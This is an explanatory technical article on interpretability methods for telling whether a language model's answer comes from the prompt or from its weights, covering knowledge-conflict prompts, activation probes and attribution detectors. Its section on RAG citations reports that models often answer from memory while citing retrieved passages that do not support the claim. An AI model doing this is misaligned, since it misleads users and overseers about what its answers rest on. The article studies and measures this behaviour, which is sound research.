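# Locating where a language model stores the source of its answers: attention heads, MLP features and the limits of mean-direction probes

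## What it means for an answer to have a source, and the parts of a transformer involved

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its answer to a question can come from text in the prompt or from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Researchers call the first source contextual knowledge and the second parametric knowledge, or memory. Suppose the prompt contains the document "The capital of France is Tokyo." followed by the question "What is the capital of France?" If the model answers "Tokyo", it took the answer from the document. If it answers "Paris", the answer came from memory, because the word "Paris" does not appear in the prompt.

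A knowledge conflict occurs when the text in a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore the supplied context in such cases, and that the weights can also hold conflicting versions of the same fact. This matters to anyone who gives a model documents to update or correct it.

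### Availability, use, report and time of learning

The question "where did this answer come from?" can refer to three things. Source availability is whether the prompt, the weights or both contain the answer, regardless of which the model uses. Source use is which of the available sources caused the answer. Source report is the model's reply when asked where the answer came from.

When the model learned a fact during training is also a separate question from whether an answer came from memory. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that activations, the vectors a model computes while it runs, linearly encode how recently in training information was learned. Facts learned early and late in training are both memory, so a measurement that tells them apart doesn't show whether a given answer came from memory.

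The France example has three useful versions. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested all three in *Context or Knowledge*, using four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They instructed each model to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted prior knowledge, and after each answer they asked the model to name its source as "context" or "knowledge".

| Document | Where the given answer was available | Answer | Source use | Source report |
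|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Document only | Tokyo | Document | context |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Document and weights | Paris | Undetermined | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Weights only | Paris | Memory | knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues kept a run only if its answer and report matched those in the table. Between 92% and 100% of runs qualified, except with irrelevant documents on the smallest model, where 81–82% did.

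In the middle row, the model's weights and the document both supply "Paris", so a source can be available without being used. Taking away one source at a time can't show which one caused the answer. Without the document, the model still answers "Paris" from memory. If the fact could be erased from the weights, the model could still answer "Paris" by copying from the document. Neither source is necessary, so removal shows no effect for either one, although something did produce the answer. A conflict prompt avoids this problem because the two sources lead to different words, but a model may handle a contradiction differently from the ordinary case in which document and memory agree.

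A model can also use a source to varying degrees. *NanoKnow* (2026) studies nanochat, a small model whose entire pre-training corpus is searchable, and divides questions by whether their answers occur in that corpus. Even when the prompt included a document containing the answer, nanochat was more accurate on questions whose answers were in the corpus. This suggests that memory helped it use the document, though those questions may also concern more familiar subjects, which would make any document about them easier to process. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that retrieval systems give a model evidence without guaranteeing that the model uses it.

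The reports in the table look sensible, but they leave the middle row ambiguous. A model that reported "context" whenever a supporting document was available would give the same three reports as a model that tracked which source it used. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own evidence, the internal state behind the report may encode availability, use or both.

### The residual stream and the components that write to it

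To find the source inside a model one has to know what there is to look at. Current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, usually some thousands of numbers long, at every token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned representation of the token. Each layer then adds to it twice, once through a set of attention heads and once through an MLP layer (a multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward part of the layer). This running vector is the residual stream. For a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, its final value at one position is

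$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{H} a_{k,r} + m_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_{k,r}$ is the output of head $r$ in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this sum central to the field, since it divides the computation into contributions from single components. The contributions are not independent, however. Each component computes its output from the stream as earlier components left it, so a change to one early term alters many later ones. The formula also omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. For a fixed input this comes close to multiplying the contributions by a common factor.

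An attention head has two jobs, and different weights do each. At position $t$ it writes

$$a_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_V h_{t'}, \qquad A_{t,t'} = \operatorname{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_{t'})}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The weights $A_{t,t'}$ determine which positions the head reads from. They are large where the query vector $W_Q h_t$ of the current position matches the key vector $W_K h_{t'}$ of an earlier one. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from those positions and transform it on the way. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, call these two pairs the QK and OV matrices. In the France example, a head at the last position might put most of its weight on the token "Tokyo" in the document and write a vector that makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next word.

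An MLP layer works on each position separately:

$$m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ switches some of them on and others off, and $W_2$ turns the result into an update to the stream. Many recent models use gated or mixture-of-experts versions of this formula, but in these too, only attention moves information between positions. Any information from the document that affects the answer must therefore pass through an attention head, and an MLP layer at the final position can use the document only after attention has moved information from it to that position.

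While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of every earlier token at every layer in the key-value cache, so it does not have to recompute them. They depend on context, so the tokens of "What is the capital of France?" have different keys and values depending on which document came before them. A researcher can therefore keep the visible text fixed and swap the cached state. Afendulev and colleagues use this method to distinguish the text the model saw from the state it computed while processing that text.

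A direction is a unit vector $u$ in the space of the residual stream or another activation. The inner product $\langle h, u\rangle$ measures how much of an activation $h$ lies along $u$, and a researcher can read or change this value. Much of the search for source information involves looking for a direction along which document answers and memory answers differ. Finding one does not rule out others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a single concept may have several representations across layers and components.

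A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. The score for token $v$ is $z_v = w_v \cdot h_L$, where $w_v$ is that token's vector in the model's output matrix, the unembedding. In a conflict the interesting quantity is usually a difference:

$$z_{\text{Tokyo}} - z_{\text{Paris}} = (w_{\text{Tokyo}} - w_{\text{Paris}})\cdot h_L.$$

If the difference is 2, "Tokyo" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "Paris". Because $h_L$ is a sum, this difference is also a sum, to which each head and MLP layer contributes a share that is positive if it favours the document and negative if it favours memory. These shares measure only direct effects, so a head with a share near zero can still determine the answer by changing what a later head attends to.

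### The early account of factual recall

Research on whether a model answers from context or from memory builds on an account of memory developed between 2021 and 2023, using models that are small by present standards. In 2021 Geva and others proposed that MLP layers behave like key-value memories (unrelated to the key-value cache), in which $W_1$ detects a pattern in the input and $W_2$ writes an associated output. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the work that followed. Dai and others argued in 2022 that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is stored in two to five MLP neurons, which they named knowledge neurons. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer and had little effect on other tokens. The same year, Meng and others proposed that recall happens in the middle MLP layers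 and that attention carries the result to the output.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) took about 1,200 queries each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models completed correctly. They blocked the final position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") over a window of layers. In the middle-to-upper layers, this reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers.

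They then examined the vector at the last token of the subject. As it rose through the layers, its projection onto the vocabulary increasingly favoured words connected with the subject, until close to half of its top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the update from at least one attention layer to the final position had the eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The usual summary of these results is that early MLP layers add attributes to the subject's representation, and later attention heads extract the attribute that the question asks for.

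A team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes whose sport the model could name. The first two layers gather the parts of the athlete's name onto its last token, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and a few heads, mainly head 20 of layer 16, carry it to the output. When the team replaced this last step with a linear classifier computed from that head's weights and the unembedding, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When the team also simplified the lookup, accuracy was 85% at layer 6 and reached 94% when more layers were included. This is among the clearest accounts of its kind, but it covers only three sports and excludes athletes the model got wrong.

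In the France example, the vector at "France" would hold Paris along with other information about France, and heads at the final position would retrieve it. If the model answers "Tokyo" instead, heads retrieve that from the document. An attention head may perform the last step in both cases, so a head with a large effect on the answer could be drawing on either source. Heads can also supply facts from their own weights, so MLP layers cannot be equated with memory and attention with context. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link the subject to the attribute.

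Niu and colleagues object to the claim about single neurons. They ran the knowledge-neuron search on grammar, and in the model BERT it traced "this" and "that" to one shared neuron and "these" and "those" to another. The search locates grammatical number as readily as it locates facts such as Canada's capital, so its results are no special evidence of a store of facts. Suppressing the neurons shifted probabilities but seldom changed the model's top prediction. Editing MLP weights by the method of Meng and others also failed to carry over to synonyms or to the reversed statement (a model edited to say "The capital of Canada is Rome" should also say "Rome is the capital of Canada"). Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Hase and others had found in 2023 that a fact can be changed by editing weights other than those where tracing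 located it, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited weights stored the fact.

Whether such patterns should be called "knowledge" is partly a question of definition. The criticism of the claim that single neurons store facts seems right, but it weakens the enrich-then-extract account much less. That account is based on interventions over whole ranges of layers and doesn't require any fact to have its own neuron.

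### Four methods and the order of work

Researchers in this field mainly use four methods. Probing trains a simple classifier to read a property, such as the source of the answer, from a model's activations. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the same activation from another run and measures how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to a value from another prompt. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs.

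Prompts have to come before any of these, because answers can't be labelled by source unless the prompts create a conflict between the sources or separate them in some other way. Once the answers are labelled, the next step is to train a probe, which takes little compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, since a property can be readable from an activation that the model never uses for it. The direction a probe finds therefore needs a demanding test by intervention. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) point out in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* that even successful steering does not establish that the unedited model uses that direction to choose between sources.

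If a direction passes its tests, the next step is to find which components produce it. This involves patching attention heads one at a time, then using sparse autoencoders to search the MLP layers and the residual stream for finer features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. The last step is to examine the model's report of its source. The model gives this report in answer to a separate question, so the state that produces it may differ from the state that produced "Tokyo".

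## Building prompts that separate context from memory

A probing or patching experiment starts from two groups of runs, one in which the answer came from a document in the prompt and one in which it came from the model's memory. Researchers can't observe the source of an answer directly, so they infer it from how they built the prompt and which word the model produced. If the groups also differ in another way, a probe may pick up that difference instead. Researchers commonly use four prompt designs, each with its own confound.

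| Design | Runs compared | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict prompt | "The capital of France is Tokyo.", answered "Tokyo" or "Paris" | How the model resolved the contradiction, and the answer word |
| Supporting or irrelevant document | "The capital of France is Paris." or "The capital of Canada is Ottawa.", both answered "Paris" | Whether the document contained the answer |
| Withheld entity | A passage with an unfamiliar name left in, or with a familiar name taken out | How well known the subject is, and whether the prompt contained the answer |
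| Fixed document, changed framing | "The capital of France is Tokyo.", with an instruction to trust or to doubt it | The instruction, and usually the answer word |

### What each design confounds

Conflict prompts go back to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), which swapped the answer in a passage for a different entity. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, took each substitute from another fact of the same relation, so that a city replaced a city. They then measured how far the model, ATLAS, leaned towards the document:

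$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{substitute}\mid\text{context})}{P(\text{true answer}\mid\text{context})}.$$

When a prompt's context contradicts the model's memory, the answers are easy to label, but *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* argues that such prompts mix the source of an answer with how the model resolves the conflict.

The wording of the document also affects whether the model uses it. Farahani and Johansson asked ATLAS for the capital of Sweden. It answered "Milan", with a probability of 0.95, when the document said "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden". It went back to "Stockholm" when the document said "Milan has been the capital since 1634". It answered "Milan" again, with a probability of 0.98, when the document only called Milan well known in Sweden, which doesn't answer the question. In these examples, a mention of Sweden affected the answer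 more than a statement about its capital. An activation that separates the "Milan" runs from the "Stockholm" runs might therefore encode whether the document looks relevant.

Researchers often summarise conflict experiments with the memorisation ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substitute. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two question sets for a model trained to read several passages at once. Reliance on memory rose when fewer of the retrieved passages contained the answer. The ratio leaves out every response that matches neither answer. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) keeps them in view by sorting the first 256 generated tokens into four classes (memory only, context only, both,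 neither) and dividing by all items.

Comparing a supporting document with an irrelevant one avoids the contradiction and keeps the answer word the same, but source use then varies together with source availability, as it does in the runs that Afendulev and colleagues compared. Availability is easy to read from activations. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained a linear classifier on a single hidden layer, before the model had generated anything, to tell whether the retrieved evidence was sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. Its accuracy reached 0.91, and it worked across 16 models. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) found that a random or distracting document on its own shifts a model's representations substantially, but when a relevant document is added, they stay close to those produced by the relevant document alone. A probe trained on supporting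 and irrelevant documents could therefore score well by detecting relevance rather than source use.

The withheld-entity design gives the model only one source at a time. The AttriWiki dataset, for example, removes a name from a passage if the model knows it and leaves it in if the model doesn't. This identifies the source of the answer without a passage that contradicts the model's memory, but the source the model uses is always the only one available, and the two groups of passages differ in how famous their subjects are. Invented facts are another way to rule out memory. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks that use them for comparing invented material with an unrelated factual test, or for regenerating whole passages, which can change the sentence structure and where the evidence appears. It fills the same annotated templates with real and with fictitious content, which keeps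 the document structure and the logic of the question fixed.

The remaining design keeps the document, and with it availability, constant. Researchers change an instruction, or the authority that the prompt gives to a claim, as Shih and colleagues do by calling the same false statement definite or an unverified rumour. An instruction leaves its own trace in the activations, however. Afendulev and colleagues tried to subtract it. Let $P_D$ be the instruction to follow a relevant document, $P_M$ a warning that the document may be wrong, and $\bar V$ the average value vector (the part of the key-value cache that attention copies) over a stretch of text. They computed

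$$d = \operatorname{mean}\Big[\big(\bar V(\text{Tokyo}, P_D) - \bar V(\text{Tokyo}, P_M)\big) - \big(\bar V(\text{irrelevant}, P_D) - \bar V(\text{irrelevant}, P_M)\big)\Big].$$

The second bracket estimates the effect of the instruction when there is nothing in the document to follow. Subtracting it is only a partial control, because the model answers "Tokyo" under one instruction and "Paris" under the other, and the difference between those words can enter $d$. A direction that works across designs with different confounds would be better evidence than a high score on any one design.

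### Checks before measuring activations

The first check is whether the model knows the fact without the document. If a model has never learned the capital of Canada and reads that it is Rome, it will answer "Rome". This will look like a preference for the document, even though the model had no competing memory. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the memorisation ratio doesn't distinguish these cases from ones where the model follows the context over its memory. Afendulev and colleagues replaced the document with neutral filler and asked each model the question. They accepted a fact if the first 12 tokens contained the true value and not the planned substitute. Farahani and Johansson kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without the document.

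One wrong answer is poor evidence that a model doesn't know something, since another phrasing might have worked. A single correct answer is better evidence that it does, so *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* tried three phrasings and counted a name as known if any of them produced it. This discards some usable examples but lets fewer remembered names into the context-only group.

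The prompts also need to have the same number of tokens. If "Paris" is one token and its substitute is three, every later token moves by two positions, and a researcher who copies an activation to the same position in the other run puts it at a different point in the text. Afendulev and colleagues gave all documents for a given fact the same length under each model's tokenizer.

The answers themselves also need balancing. If the document's answer were "purple" in most runs and the answer from memory were "green", the average difference between the groups would partly be the difference between two colour words. Shih and colleagues balanced twelve colours so that no colour was associated with high or low authority. Balancing is harder for relations with few possible answers, such as the 21 continent questions in Afendulev and colleagues' pool, which have only six continents as answers.

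A direction should then be tested on relations or subjects that were not used to fit it. Afendulev and colleagues fitted some directions on capitals, continents, languages and chemical symbols and tested them on authors, painters, composers and inventors. Shih and colleagues held out 84 objects in a task about materials, but in the matching comparison on colours they used the same 36 subjects for estimation and evaluation, so the colour result is weaker evidence about new facts.

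A text-only baseline measures how well a prompt's wording predicts whether the answer comes from context or memory. It is a classifier trained on the words of the prompts, with no access to the model's activations. On AttriWiki, such classifiers reached a macro-F1 (the average over both classes of a score combining precision and recall) of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Part of any probe's success on that data could therefore come from the wording.

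A study should also state how many runs its eligibility filter drops. For the fixed-document contrast, Afendulev and colleagues needed items on which the model followed the false document under one instruction, followed memory under the other, ignored an irrelevant document under both, and reported its source accordingly. On OLMo-3-7B, 48.4% of items qualified, which left too few pairs to use one of the planned splits. On Qwen3-8B, 77.9% qualified. The resulting direction therefore describes only cases where the model followed its instructions.

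### Counterfactual value substitution

These designs are meant to build clean groups, not to measure how often a model answers from memory while appearing to rely on documents. That frequency matters in practice for retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches passages and the model cites them. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, whose passage supports the sentence, from a faithful one, whose passage the model used. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model might answer from memory and add a merely plausible citation.

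Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. They ran five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 factual questions, each with five retrieved passages. They looked for a number, typically a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages but not in the question. They replaced it with a false value everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. They labelled the claim contextual if the model now gave the false value, and parametric if it repeated the original.

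Qwen2.5-7B was given passages edited to date the first iPhone to 1967, and it wrote that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967, which is false but faithful to the documents. For the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the same model wrote the true year, 1977, and cited three passages, although the year in the edited text was 1952.

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, close to the share among claims from context, so a reader could not have told the two apart by whether they had a citation.

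These rates depend on how far the false value lies from the true one. The headline figures come from moving years by 18 to 40, the default distance. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved the year by 2 to 5, 8.2% at the default distance and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. On Qwen2.5-14B, the corresponding rates were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, and Abbas and colleagues accept that what they measure is better described as resistance to contradicting evidence than as provenance in general. Conflict prompts have the same confound. A model could use an unedited passage but resist an edited one, and the protocol would label its claim parametric.

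The number of retrieved passages made no significant difference, but the rate on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5.4% to 12.6% as the number of worked examples in the prompt increased from zero to four. The restriction to numbers may also raise the rates. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* found that an older question-answering model kept its original answer more often for dates and numbers than for people, places and organisations.

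Between 19% and 24% of records had no label because the answer contained neither value. Qwen2.5-14B also gave a kind of response that the protocol did not cover. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, it gave both the planted value and the remembered one and added that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as contextual. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

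Three graduate students who were not authors judged 120 of this model's answers without seeing the automatic labels. Each agreed with the labels on 77% to 82% of items, and their majority vote agreed on 82.8%, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.66. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 75% to 81% of items. The majority differed from the label on 20 items. In 18 of these, the label was contextual and the annotators chose parametric, and in 15 of those 18 the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. The annotators saw only text, so their agreement supports the protocol's labels more than any claim about what caused the answers.

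### An error in the protocol

In an earlier round of annotation, the annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them because the first version of the protocol changed the text of the passages but not their titles. For example, a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might have the year 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 could have copied it from the title, but the protocol labelled the answer parametric, meaning that it came from memory. Depending on the condition, between 31% and 95% of the claims first labelled parametric still had the true value visible in a title or in the question.

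| Model | Question set | Rate with titles edited | Rate with titles left alone | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 15.7% | 22.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 6.5% | 12.4% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 8.2% | 18.7% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 4.5% | 14.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 2.4% | 16.2% | 6.8 |

On ASQA, the main question set, the leak roughly doubled the rate for the two Qwen models and raised it by about 40% for Llama. The corrected figures for ELI5 (long explanations) and QAMPARI (lists of entities) are based on four and three claims respectively, so the size of the change on those sets is uncertain.

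The uncorrected rates fell between 12% and 22% on every set, so Abbas and colleagues at first took them for a stable finding. A probe trained on the uncorrected labels would have learned from a memory group that contained many copied answers. Any design that swaps an entity carries the same risk, so the researcher has to replace the original entity in headings, captions and metadata as well as in the body, and discard items where it still appears in the question.

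### What the best detector measures

Abbas and colleagues then looked for a way to identify claims from memory without editing the passages and asking again. They compared methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one parametric and one contextual claim at random, and let $s$ be the detector's score, with higher values meaning memory. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{par}} > s_{\text{ctx}}) + \tfrac12 P(s_{\text{par}} = s_{\text{ctx}}).$$

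A detector that guesses gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC measures only ranking and doesn't depend on how rare parametric claims are, so when they are rare, a detector can have a respectable AUROC even though most of its alarms are false.

The standard way to verify a citation is to use an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether a passage supports a sentence. The other method in the table compares the model's next-token distributions at the position of the disputed number, with and without the documents.

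| Model | Claims from memory | AUROC, entailment | AUROC, contrast at the disputed token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 0.553 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 0.452 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 0.505 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 0.526 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 0.506 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 0.540 | 0.697 |

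Entailment checking performed at chance on every model, and three other entailment models did no better. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with what it wrote, so the check passes. This explains ordinary retrieval well, where document and memory agree, but it fits their test less well because they had removed the true value from every passage. In this experiment, the verifier missed contradictions between claims and their cited passages. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 parametric claims had a cited passage containing the number in the claim, yet parametric claims had higher entailment scores on average than contextual ones.

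The contrast at the disputed token averaged 0.79. It uses entropy, $H = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$, which is low when the model is confident of the next token. The detector computes

$$\Delta H = H(\text{without documents}) - H(\text{with documents}).$$

If the model already knew the number, the documents reduce its uncertainty very little, so a small $\Delta H$ points to memory. Averaging a similar contrast over the whole sentence lowered the AUROC to between 0.67 and 0.70, because only about one token in a dozen carries the disputed value. Deleting passages one at a time and measuring the drop in likelihood gave about 0.61. The weakness of deletion, as described earlier, is that another source can often supply the same number. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) also found attribution methods near chance at telling context from memory when the context overlaps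 with the model's knowledge.

Most of the useful signal came from the model's confidence without the documents. With the documents in the prompt, the entropy and the log-probability at the disputed token were no better than chance on five of the six models. They fell below chance on the smallest model, but it had only six parametric claims. Without the documents, entropy alone averaged an AUROC of 0.77 on the five larger models, the same as $\Delta H$, so the comparison with the documents added almost nothing.

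That confidence reflects what the model knew. On Qwen2.5-7B, Abbas and colleagues split the claims by whether the model could produce the value without documents. Of the 220 it could produce, 13.2% were answered from memory (parametric), against 2.9% of the other 205. In the remaining 191 of those 220 cases, the model followed the edited passage. Among the claims the model knew, where a detector would be most useful, the AUROC fell to 0.651. The authors conclude that their detector measures what the model knew, not what it used, and leave separating the two as an open problem.

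The detector is also too weak to deploy. At most 45% of the claims it flagged on any model came from memory. If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, that share must exceed 50% for flagging to do more good than harm. The detector's score on Qwen2.5-7B also fell from 0.760 to 0.668 when the disputed number wasn't identified for it.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that any detector that reads the model's state while the documents are present is measuring the wrong quantity. Their evidence covers only output probabilities. They did not test any method based on attention or hidden states, and they acknowledge that these could carry information that the output distribution lacks.

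## Reading the source from hidden states with a probe

Abbas and colleagues found that, when the documents were in the prompt, the output probabilities of most models did not indicate where an answer came from. A model computes those probabilities from its last residual-stream vector, and a measure such as entropy reduces them to one number. A probe uses that vector or vectors from earlier layers. In Llama-3-8B each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a probe may find information that entropy discards.

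### Fitting and testing a probe

The researcher first chooses which token's hidden state to probe. For the prompt "The capital of France is Tokyo. What is the capital of France?", the candidates include "Tokyo" in the document, "France" in the question, the last token of the prompt and the first token of the answer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Tokyo" contains nothing about the question that follows. The vector at the first answer token contains the word the model chose, which gives the probe an extra clue. A probe at the last token of the prompt has to predict the source before the model has produced any of the answer.

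The researcher then runs the model on every prompt, saves the activation at the chosen position in every layer, and fits a probe to each layer. The test prompts should come from relations the probe has not seen. Accuracy on the training prompts means very little when the activations have more dimensions than there are prompts, because a linear classifier can then almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. The researcher also needs separate data for choosing the layer, since the best of 32 test scores is partly luck.

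Accuracy can hide differences between layers. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, trained linear probes to tell whether the evidence given to LLaMA 2 was factual or counterfactual. Accuracy was often too high to distinguish one layer from another, so they used $\mathcal V$-usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R).$$

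This is the number of bits by which the activation $R$ reduces the probe's uncertainty about the label $Y$. With two equally common labels, a probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.6 has perfect accuracy but scores only 0.26 bits. If it gives them 0.99, it scores 0.99 bits. The measure generally rose through the layers, and it rose earlier at words tied to the fact, such as a person's name, than at other words in the question. These probes were trained to predict what the document claimed, not which source the model used.

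### Mean difference and logistic regression

Let $h$ be an activation, and let $\mu_C$ and $\mu_M$ be the average activations over the training runs in which the model answered from context and from memory. The mean-difference direction is

$$d = \mu_C - \mu_M,$$

and the probe's score for a new run is $d^\top h$. If the runs come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

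A logistic probe learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ that make the training labels as probable as possible under

$$P(\text{context} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}.$$

Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

Linear discriminant analysis connects the two methods. Suppose that the activations in each group follow a Gaussian distribution, and that both groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how activations vary within a group. The terms that are quadratic in $h$ then cancel, and the log of the likelihood ratio is

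$$\log \frac{p(h \mid C)}{p(h \mid M)} = d^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \text{constant}.$$

The best direction for telling the groups apart is therefore $w_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1} d$, the mean difference rescaled by the inverse covariance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that logistic regression converges to this direction as the amount of data grows, and that under these assumptions no other score has a higher AUROC.

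For example, if the groups differ by 1 along each of two independent coordinates, with variances of 9 and 1, the mean difference is $(1, 1)$. This direction gives the noisier coordinate as much weight as the other and has an AUROC of 0.67. Dividing each component by its variance gives the rescaled direction $(1/9, 1)$, which has an AUROC of 0.77.

The two directions agree when activations vary equally in all directions, so that $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes the mean difference as this special case of discriminant analysis. They also agree when $d$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ then changes its length and leaves its direction alone. In practice, a few thousand prompts can't determine a covariance matrix with more than eight million distinct entries, so researchers often compute

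$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the discriminant direction, and as $\lambda$ grows it turns towards the mean difference.

Logistic regression can still find a useful direction that the averages don't reveal when the Gaussian assumption fails, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). But a direction that separates the classes better doesn't necessarily have more effect on the model's outputs. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), mean-difference probes classified true and false statements about as well as logistic regression probes, and their directions had more causal influence on the outputs.

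### Probes trained on contradictions

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, seem to have been the first to train a probe to predict which source a model had used. Each prompt contains a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, as in "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They took the facts from ParaRel, a collection of subjects, relations and objects, and first recorded each model's own answer, whether or not it was true. They then wrote prompts with three alternatives to that answer, one per prompt, using the objects of the same relation to which the model gave the lowest probability. They excluded facts whose answer resembles the subject, such as Croatia and Croatian.

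Tighidet and colleagues labeled a run contextual if the model repeated the object planted in the prompt and parametric if it gave its original answer. They discarded runs with any other answer. Mistral-7B still answered "Microsoft" when the prompt said that Toyota owned OneDrive, so that run was parametric. Llama-3-8B answered "Lyon" when the prompt placed the headquarters of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Lyon, so that run was contextual. The models mostly followed the prompt, so balancing the two groups reduced about 10,000 prompts to about 2,000.

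They fitted linear classifiers to the outputs of the attention and MLP layers and to the MLP neurons, and tested each classifier on a group of relations it had not seen. Accuracy was highest at the last token of the relation in the unfinished sentence, just before the answer. It reached 87% there on layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers also identified the source better than chance at the planted object, before the model had processed the query. They were more accurate on MLP activations than on attention outputs.

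The 87% is the best result from many combinations of model, layer and position. When Tighidet and colleagues changed the random seed for balancing, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of up to 11 points, though the general pattern held. Their average also weights relations by size. One group, covering geography, politics and language, has 2,815 examples, while six of the other seven have between 6 and 249.

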